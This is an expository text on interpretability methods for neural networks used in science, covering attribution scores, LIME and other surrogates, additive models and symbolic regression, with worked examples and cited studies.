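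Passing the tests does not establish much either. A method that reversed the sign of every gradient would pass both, yet it would give the wrong direction for the effect of every small change to an input.

### Disagreement between methods

The methods also disagree on real data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six of them on four datasets and eight predictive models. The methods were the gradient, a smoothed gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. The researchers measured how often two methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs.

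For a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news sentences by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, KernelSHAP and LIME agreed closely when they scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work.

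The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, whereas integrated gradients divides the change in output from a baseline among the inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient multiplied by the input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, while the plain gradient did not. The same is true in the two-input example, where multiplying the gradient by the input at (3, 1) gives (3, −1), the same scores that integrated gradients gives from a baseline of (0, 0). Scores that measure different things can all be correct, but a user who treats them as interchangeable will draw false conclusions from some of them.

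*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree about them. Methods that share a baseline all give the same scores for a linear model, so this training may work partly by making a network more nearly linear. If so, the network would become easier to predict, but agreement alone wouldn't prove that it had.

Scores can also change when a scientist trains the same model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied this mainly in models built from decision trees. In 68% of 77 public datasets, SHAP rankings were unstable when only the random seed for training changed. The cause is correlated inputs. If two thermometers measure the same end of the metal rod, a model that uses only the first predicts as well as a model that uses only the second. Correct rankings for the two models must therefore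 put the thermometers in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models, which makes the scores stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. A tie between the thermometers is the right answer for someone who wants to learn about the rod, but not for someone who has to predict what one particular model will do when one thermometer fails.

### When scores are no better than guessing

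Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

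Two tiny networks with one input illustrate the problem:

g(x) = ReLU(x) and h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2).

Both networks, g and h, output 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3. With a baseline of 0, a complete method must assign the whole difference in output to the only input, so x scores 3 in both cases. But when x rises from 3 to 4, g rises to 4 and h falls to 2. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall, and if the two networks are equally likely, their guess will be no better than chance.

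The difficulty remains with more inputs. If a network adds up a separate function of each input, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input the same score it would get if its function stood alone, and any of those functions could be like g or like h.

A user can still learn how the model responds to changes in the input in several ways. If the user knows that the model is linear, the score reveals the slope, because a score of 3 for a move of 3 units means a slope of 1. The gradient, which is not a complete method, correctly gives 1 for g and −1 for h at x = 3, though only for small changes. The user can also run the network at x = 4. The theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks bend like h between the baseline and the input. It rules out a general guarantee, so a scientist who relies on these scores needs some other reason to think the network doesn't bend in this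 way.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025, revised November 2026) sets out what such a reason would have to be. Suppose a user knows what class of functions a model belongs to and has seen its output for one input. An explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out some further pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because changing such a function in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there without altering its outputs on the sample. SHAP scores are equally uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and seeing the scores for any finite number of additional inputs does not help.

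These explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, it is enough to know limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change. Suppose the slope is 1 at the current input and can change by at most 0.5 for each unit that the input moves. Then raising the input by one unit must increase the output by between 0.75 and 1.25. This is a supported qualitative prediction, but it depends on the limit as well as the gradient, and the gradient does not provide the limit. A ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps, so its user would instead need to know how far away the nearest kink is. In the two-input example at (3, 1), the gradient stays the same until x₂ reaches 3.

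The negative results assume a strict standard, under which the user must rule out functions with certainty. A physicist might reasonably think it unlikely that a network trained on heat flow has a tiny, sharp wiggle at the input of interest. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to future research. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding faults in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

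### From a score to a finding

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that methods such as SHAP only approximate what a network does, but argues that they can still produce scientific knowledge. Scientists have long learned from models they know to be partly false. In Oh's view, an attribution can similarly suggest a hypothesis about the world, as long as researchers state the attribution's limits and test the hypothesis by other means.

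Oh's example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who analysed images of stained human pancreas tissue with neural networks. They used attributions and attention weights, which determine how much a network favours each part of an image, to see what the networks relied on. This led them to look at fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They measured the distances in micrometres and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Their statistical model adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, patient group and staining method. They suggest that signals from the fat cells may affect the islets, but confirming this would require a separate experiment.

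The finding rests on the measured distances and would stand even if the attributions had misdescribed the networks. It is good evidence that attributions can help researchers decide where to look, but much weaker evidence that the researchers understood the networks. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that a saliency map is not a complete explanation, and that the person looking at it has to supply the rest. A map that highlights a fat cell does not show whether the network would be more or less confident of diabetes if the cell were further away. Oh acknowledges relying mainly on this one case, so it is unclear how often attributions lead researchers to something false.

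Attributions are most reliable when the user has a narrow question and picks the method that answers it. The gradient shows whether the output rises or falls when one input changes slightly. Shapley values with a stated baseline give the average effect of switching an input from its baseline value to its actual one. Running the network at (3, 2) is better than either method for finding out what happens when x₂ rises from 1 to 2. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once the user has defined a specific task, running the model repeatedly can work better than many attribution methods.

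But running the network does not make it intelligible. To predict its outputs without running it, scientists need a rule that covers inputs they have not tried. Attributions for many inputs can help them find one. In the two-input example, the gradient is (1, −1) at (3, 1) and (5, 2), and (−1, 1) at (1, 3) and (2, 6). A person who notices that the signs depend on which input is larger has almost discovered that the network computes the distance between them. With 20 inputs that interact, a table of gradients may contain an equally regular pattern, but a person would be far less likely to spot it.

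## Simpler models that stand in for the network

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, fitted to the network's outputs instead of to recorded data. Scientists can read a surrogate's rule directly, whereas with a table of gradients they have to work out the network's rule themselves. They can then use the surrogate to predict what the network will do. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. A local surrogate imitates the network near one input, and a global surrogate imitates it across all inputs.

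### Fitting a line near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. It works for any model because it only needs to run the model on chosen inputs. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, leaving out some of the words in a text or greying out some patches of a photograph, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula with only a few variables to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

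In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the network, L measures how badly g fits it near the input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, the penalty is zero if the formula has at most K variables and infinite if it has more. L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

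D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but words such as "Posting" and "Host" had large coefficients in the surrogates. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere, which its test accuracy did not reveal.

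In the two-input example, if the altered copies of (3, 1) stay close enough that x₁ is always larger than x₂, LIME finds the formula x₁ − x₂, which is what the network computes there. At (1, 3), however, the formula gives −2 and the network gives 2.

The surrogate can also be wrong at the input it is meant to explain. Suppose the input is (2, 2) and the copies are (3, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1). The network outputs 1 for all four copies, so the best linear surrogate is the constant 1. It matches every copy, but the network outputs 0 at (2, 2), and changing either number alone by 1 would raise the output to 1. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes the general problem that a surrogate can be faithful on average over a neighbourhood but wrong in the part the user reads.

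Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses nonlinear local surrogates instead and reports smaller errors than LIME's for three kinds of model, but a nonlinear formula is usually harder to reason with.

### Simple models of the whole network

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 4. The best global linear surrogate for the two-input example is then the constant 4/3, the average distance between the inputs. Replacing each input x with 4 − x turns high inputs into low ones but leaves the distance unchanged, so the output has no overall tendency to rise or fall with either input. The surrogate therefore explains none of the variance in the network's output, even though that output depends entirely on the two inputs.

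A decision tree can do better. With three questions, it can test whether each input is above 2. If both are on the same side of 2, it predicts 2/3, and otherwise it predicts 2. These are the average distances in the two cases. This tree explains half the variance. A tree that divides each input's range into four equal parts needs 15 questions and explains 84%.

Yet a reader could study the larger tree for a long time without realising that the network computes a distance. The tree also gives the same prediction for all inputs that end up on the same branch. When x₂ is 0.5, raising x₁ from 3.2 to 3.8 doesn't change the tree's prediction, but it raises the network's output from 2.7 to 3.3. So a surrogate can be close to the network's outputs almost everywhere and still mislead scientists about the effects of small changes to the inputs.

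In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that grows such trees automatically. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data, because each question divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by inventing new examples that belong on each branch and having the network classify them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. A question can have the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"

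TREPAN extends the tree first where this could most improve fidelity, as measured by

(share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on that branch).

A branch that receives 30% of inputs and agrees with the network on 80% of them scores 0.06. The program would extend it before a branch that receives 10% of inputs and agrees on 50% of them, which scores 0.05. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

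They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. Accuracy is the percentage classified correctly. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the data with a standard program, C4.5.

| Task | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: tree grown from data | Accuracy: extracted tree | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
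| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than the trees grown from data, though the difference was not statistically significant for promoters, the places where the copying of a gene starts. The extracted trees also had fewer questions, with an average of 10 for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees.

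A surrogate's fidelity to the network can differ from its accuracy. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed about 14.3% of the examples. If the only possible answers are "promoter" and "not a promoter", one of them must be right each time, and judging by the figures, the tree was right in about 40% of these cases. Conversely, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out, a surrogate may faithfully reproduce a model's mistakes.

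A surrogate with high fidelity can also be uninformative. If a network predicts crop failure for 5% of fields, a surrogate that never predicts failure has a fidelity of 95% but is useless for learning when the network predicts failure.

Distillation, the method behind the compact models of visual cortex, also trains a new model on an old one's outputs. According to *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), people generally use it to save computation or improve predictions rather than to explain. The distilled model may be another neural network, as it was for the visual cortex, in which case its size and structure limit how intelligible it is.

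### Different runs, different formulas

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, each time with 1,000 altered copies and a limit of five input variables. Only three variables appeared consistently, and their order varied. A random forest isn't a neural network, but *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) also found some instability when LIME explained neural networks that classify text. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME.

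In the two-input example at (2, 2), LIME finds x₁ − x₂ if the copies happen to be (3, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 1), but x₂ − x₁ if they are (1, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 2). A user would draw opposite conclusions about both inputs.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a statistical test that makes the program draw more copies until its choice of variables is likely to stay the same. This removes much of the randomness, but a stable surrogate may still be unfaithful. For example, with many copies spread evenly around (2, 2), LIME would reliably give both inputs a coefficient of about zero.

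### A biased model that looked harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could exploit these methods. In one experiment, they used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and a classifier that labelled defendants high-risk purely because they were African American. They built a disguised version of the classifier that would make the same decisions about real defendants.

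For every defendant in the test data, LIME attributed the disguised model's decision mainly to a meaningless variable unrelated to race. For one defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0. The version built to deceive SHAP hid the role of race in 84% of cases, though it matched the original classifier's decisions only 91% of the time.

The deception was possible because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, and a model can respond differently to these than to real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a way to detect the disguise and recover the variables the model relies on. It finds SHAP easier to defend because SHAP's artificial inputs are more realistic. A survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), lists several other defences, including methods that generate more realistic inputs.

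Scientists seldom have to worry that a colleague has disguised a model, but LIME can mislead them even when no one has. A maize network's training data contain no fields with both desert soil and monsoon rain, so its outputs for such fields may be arbitrary. If LIME varies soil and rain separately, it will create such fields, and the network's outputs for them will influence the surrogate. An agronomist might then assume that the surrogate describes ordinary fields.

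### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate misdescribes the model somewhere. If a surrogate is wrong 10% of the time and users cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, they have no reason to trust either the surrogate or the original model. Rudin proposes building readable models from the start instead.

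A scientist might welcome a perfect surrogate. "It computes the distance" matches the network in the two-input example everywhere, so anyone who knows this can discard the network. The network may still have been necessary for finding the surrogate. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees grown from the same data without a network's help, and a small model of a visual neuron did far better when it learned from a large model than when it learned from the recordings. A surrogate that matches the network perfectly only near one input cannot replace it, since the formula x₁ − x₂ gives the wrong answer at (1, 3).

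When a surrogate's fidelity is imperfect, the user can run both models on any particular input to see whether they agree. Mismatches remain unknown for inputs that nobody has tried, which are the ones a surrogate is supposed to help with.

A surrogate that agrees with the original model may also be misleading, as Rudin shows with models that predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A surrogate based on race could therefore be fairly accurate, but anyone who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

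The same could happen in agriculture. Suppose a network predicts maize yields from temperature but not altitude. In the existing records, high fields are always colder, so a surrogate based on altitude might agree with the network almost perfectly. In an unusually warm year, the network would predict better yields for the high fields, and the surrogate would not. Realistic inputs may not separate correlated variables like these, so exposing the difference beforehand would require varying temperature and altitude separately, as LIME does. But that creates artificial inputs, which may elicit behaviour that never occurs in practice. This is why LIME gave a misleading explanation of the disguised model.

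### Surrogates as idealised models

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It falsely treats the molecules as if they did not interact, but it still helps people understand gases. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that surrogates can give understanding in the same way. A surrogate works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, just as the gas law misdescribes gases and is sometimes inaccurate.

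Fleisher looks for three signs that a false assumption is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake, and finds them all in LIME. Its linear formulas simplify the network enough for people to grasp it. They set some coefficients to zero to mark the variables that make no important difference, much as the ideal gas law leaves out the forces between molecules. They also describe only how the network responds to small changes to one input. Biologists similarly use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. These assumptions remove complications that would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

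Fleisher does not regard these signs as proof, since a simple model may just be wrong, and accepts that current methods often lack good support. Fleisher claims that unfaithfulness alone does not rule out understanding. This seems right, and it answers Rudin's dilemma as a general objection to surrogates. But a particular surrogate may not deserve comparison with the gas law. At (2, 2) in the two-input example, LIME's zero coefficients wrongly mark both inputs as unimportant.

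### Knowing where a surrogate fails

Physicists know when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions between molecules barely affect the pressure, and a more exact equation can account for them with a series of corrections. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the more accurate van der Waals equation in a 25-litre container, but about 25% higher in a half-litre one. A physicist can calculate this difference before doing any experiment and explain why the law is less accurate when the molecules are closer together.

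Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison between surrogates and idealised models but argues that LIME and SHAP often fall short of such models. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, which mattered to its purpose, and the builders later removed the assumption.

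Sullivan suggests telling the two kinds of case apart by checking whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the original model, and whether the original's output stays the same without the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. For the first check, Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no experiment that directly runs the second check, but takes the results of Slack and colleagues as a sign that LIME and SHAP would not reliably pass it.

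In reply to a similar worry, Fleisher says that we also know bat evolution and the climate only through imperfect models, and that we judge those models by their predictions and other merits. Scientists can judge surrogates the same way, and more easily, since running a network again takes much less time and effort than observing another generation of bats. For example, the surrogate x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) makes no errors when each input varies by up to 1, but it is wrong at one point in eight when each varies by up to 2, and at two points in nine when each varies by up to 3. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* also stresses that fidelity depends on the region used to measure it.

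Such tests become less conclusive as the number of inputs grows. If each of twenty inputs can move up or down, there are over a million combinations, and a surrogate may fail in one that nobody tried. Users of the gas law can rely on a theory of molecules for conditions they haven't tested, but users of a surrogate have no comparable theory of the network unless they already understand it in some other way.

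Users with access to the weights can sometimes get closer to what physicists have with the gas law, which is a formula with known limits. A program can calculate where the kinks in a ReLU network's output lie, and a formula can match the network exactly between them. In a large network, however, each formula may hold only in a tiny region, so a scientist would need a great many to cover the inputs of interest.

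Oh also defends approximate explanations, but says that users must know where these depart from the truth. Oh leaves open how to measure this and how much is enough. Räz asks that scientists at least label their idealisations, and warns that later work often leaves the labels out. This does little harm for the gas law, because any physicist can work out its limits again. But someone who finds a LIME formula in a paper, without the region it was fitted to or its errors there, can't work out its limits without access to the network.

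## Replacing the network with readable models and equations

A surrogate can mislead its users because the network still makes the predictions, and the surrogate may not match it. Rudin would rather have a readable model make the predictions, so that no surrogate is needed. Scientists can fit such a model directly to their data, extract an equation from a trained network, or have a language model write one.

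### Curves that add up

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient of a linear regression with a curve:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve shows how much its input adds to or subtracts from the prediction at every value. A program learns the curves from the data and usually shifts each one so that its average is zero, which makes b the average prediction. If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a patient dies, a fixed function turns the sum into a probability.

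As an invented example, suppose Laura fits such a model to the school records, and the curve for absence stays at +0.3 up to five days and then falls steadily to −1.5 at fifteen. She can see that going from two days to four doesn't change the predicted grade, and that going from five to fifteen lowers it by 1.8 points. This holds for every student, because no other input changes the curve. An additive model therefore passes the qualitative prediction test almost as easily as a linear regression, without forcing every effect to be a straight line.

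An additive model can't represent interactions, though. Its outputs at (3, 1) and (1, 3) must add up to the same total as those at (1, 1) and (3, 3), because both totals contain f₁(1), f₁(3), f₂(1) and f₂(3) once each. In the two-input example, the totals are 4 and 0. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the best additive model explains only a fifth of the variance in the network's output. Its two curves are U-shaped, because an extreme value of one input is on average further from the other. It predicts 2.7 at (0, 0), where the distance is 0.

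The remedy is to add a pairwise term, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a program can display as a coloured square. For the two-input example, the square would have a dark stripe along the diagonal, where the inputs are equal, and would get lighter towards the two corners farthest from it. Most scientists would recognise this pattern as the distance between the two inputs. But a model with 46 inputs has 1,035 possible pairs, so programs normally keep only the few that improve the predictions most, and they leave out interactions among three or more inputs.

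Correlated inputs cause the same problem for curves as for attribution scores. In the example of the two thermometers at one end of the metal rod, a program can put the whole effect of temperature into one thermometer's curve, split it between both curves, or exaggerate one curve and use the other to cancel the excess.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5.

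Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

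Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted additive models to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, each with 46 inputs.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

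The readable models were slightly more accurate than the two collections of trees. They also contained the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see it on a graph and remove or redraw it. Editing the graph is safer than deleting the asthma column before training, because without that column the model might attach the same effect to another input that people with asthma have in common.

The asthma term reflected a real pattern. Under the care that hospitals then gave, patients with asthma died less often, so the term was valid for predicting deaths. Using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. The graph made the pattern visible, but recognizing the problem required medical knowledge.

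### When a readable model is accurate enough

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) expresses the common view that simple models are easier to interpret but can capture only relatively simple relations. Rudin thinks people greatly exaggerate this trade-off. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities and the data is properly prepared. One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, which courts use.

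Rudin also argues more generally that if the data allow a large and varied collection of good models, at least one of them is probably readable. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, as the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001. For example, someone who wants the best linear regression with five of 30 available variables has 142,506 sets to choose from, and several may have nearly the same error.

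This argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but not certain, since every good model could in principle be complicated. It is strongest when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone is arrested again depends heavily on things that no record contains, so a complex model can find little that a simple one would miss. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supports this by showing how noisier data make a larger share of simple models nearly optimal. The argument is much weaker for predicting the shapes of proteins, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape and the relation between the two is very complicated.

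Benchmarks on tabular data, in which each column is a named quantity, mostly support Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability after 68,500 training runs. But small differences remain. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, a leading type of additive model ranked below the best boosted trees and neural networks. A scientist with a table of measurements should therefore try an additive model first, then train a network on the same table to see how much accuracy, if any, the additive model loses.

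Additive models are impractical for images, sound and raw text. A curve for one pixel's brightness would mean nothing, since the same bird can appear anywhere in a photograph. Rudin's group has instead built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, and show the user which parts they matched. These networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. However, they still use ordinary hidden layers to calculate how similar two parts are, so a user can see that the network matched two wings but not what made them similar.

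Having many good models is also a problem for scientists who want to learn about the world. Breiman's equally accurate regressions might contain different variables and so suggest different accounts of what matters. Scientists can choose the most readable one because it is easier to understand, but that gives them no reason to think its account is the true one.

### Searching for a formula

An additive model still consists of curves that someone has to look at, whereas symbolic regression searches for a formula. It represents each formula as a tree, with inputs and constants at the tips and operations at the other nodes. In the tree for abs(x₁ − x₂), the absolute value is at the top, the minus sign is below it, and x₁ and x₂ are at the tips. A formula's size is the number of symbols in its tree, which is four here.

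Most programs search by imitating evolution:

1. The program creates a population of random formulas and measures how well each one fits the data.
2. It copies some of the better ones with random changes, called mutations. A mutation might replace a plus sign with a minus sign, swap one input for another or insert a new operation. The program may also exchange branches between two formulas.
3. It adjusts the constants in the new formulas to fit the data, discards most of the worse formulas and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds.

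A long enough formula can fit almost anything, including noise, so the program also penalises size. A simple version of the score, where lower is better, is

score = mean squared error + λ × size.

Suppose the data are the four examples from the first table of the two-input network: (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (10, 1), with distances of 2, 2, 0 and 9.

| Formula | Size | Mean squared error | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 1 |
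|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.75 | 1.85 | 2.75 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 7 |
| abs(x₁ − x₂) | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

With λ = 0.1 the program picks the absolute value, and with λ = 1 it picks x₁, which is wrong. For this reason, many programs report the best formula of each size and let the scientist decide how much extra length to accept for a better fit. The table also shows why the search needs a large population. The formula x₁ − x₂ is longer than x₁ and fits worse, but it is only one mutation away from the right answer, so a program that kept only the current best formula would discard it.

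The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length and the number of inputs. With two inputs and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 2.8 million ways to write a formula five operations long and about 36 trillion ways to write one ten operations long, although many of these are equivalent. With 20 inputs, the numbers are far larger. Symbolic regression therefore works best when there are few inputs and the formula being sought is short.

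### Splitting the problem with a network

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to reduce the search. It uses graph networks, which treat a system as a set of bodies. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of bodies. Another part adds up the messages each body receives and predicts how that body will move. During training, a penalty pushes the network to put as little as possible into the messages.

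They trained such networks on simulated particles that attracted or repelled one another according to various laws. The messages turned out to be the forces between the particles, rotated and rescaled. Symbolic regression then only had to find a formula for one message, which depends on two particles, rather than for the whole system. If each of two parts has a million candidate formulas, there are a trillion combinations, but searching the parts separately means trying only two million formulas.

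They also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, using data from cosmological simulations to predict how dense dark matter is at a given place from nearby clumps of it. They left the densest places out of the training data to test how well the results would hold beyond it. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the dense places. The formula extracted from the network had a larger error on the training data, 0.081, but a smaller one on the dense places, 0.089.

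So in the densest places, it helped that the formula didn't match the network exactly. The same could happen with the imperfectly trained distance network, which gave 14 at (200, 200). Symbolic regression on its outputs for small inputs would probably return abs(x₁ − x₂), which correctly gives 0 there.

### Newton's law from the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used the same approach on real observations in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, without giving it their masses. The network had to learn one number for each body, to serve as its mass, and a function for the force between any two bodies. Symbolic regression turned that function into

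F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

which is Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were also close to the true ones.

Beisbart quotes their description of the method as a way to "automatically discover the governing equations" of real systems, but objects that they built Newtonian assumptions into the network. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, that a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, and that the two bodies in a pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also assumed that the law is the same in every place and direction. These were among the hardest things for physicists to work out. The network only had to learn from the data how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

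The objection limits what the study shows about discovery, but it doesn't make the formula less intelligible. These assumptions, which Lemos and colleagues list themselves, gave the network's numbers a meaning, because physicists already know how to read a function that takes two masses and a distance and returns a force.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It had no built-in notion of force or mass. Its predictions were very accurate, even for systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and ran symbolic regression on the results. The formulas made no physical sense. One contained a sine inside another sine, and the formula changed depending on which solar systems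 were sampled.

This is probably because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses and a rule about their timing decades before Newton explained either. A transformer given the earlier part of an orbit can continue the curve in a similar way. The transformer may instead have learned something closer to Newton's law that the extra training failed to bring out, but then it is odd that the formulas differed so much between samples. Either way, its accurate predictions didn't show that it contained a readable law to extract.

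In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart says that to understand why something happens, scientists need an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the fact being explained and contains nothing irrelevant. The explanation must be at least roughly correct, and scientists must accept it, have good reason to accept it and be able to draw inferences from it. With an ordinary network, scientists usually don't meet the first of these requirements, having an explanation, because they don't know whether the network contains one.

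An extracted formula removes this difficulty because anyone can read it and accept or reject it. A physicist can infer from Newton's law of gravitation that doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. But the main reason to accept the law is that it predicts other things well, such as tides and the paths of spacecraft, and the formulas from the transformer would fail that test.

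### Models that language models write

Ordinary symbolic regression uses no knowledge of the subject being modeled, so it will try the sine of a mass as readily as the product of two masses. Language models are trained on scientific literature and can propose terms that make sense. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) divides the work into constraining models, building them and interpreting them. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, a system for the building step. It keeps a population of simulation programs, some hundreds of lines long. A language model rewrites the programs, and the system weights each one by how probable it makes the observed data. Programs with higher weights are more likely to survive.

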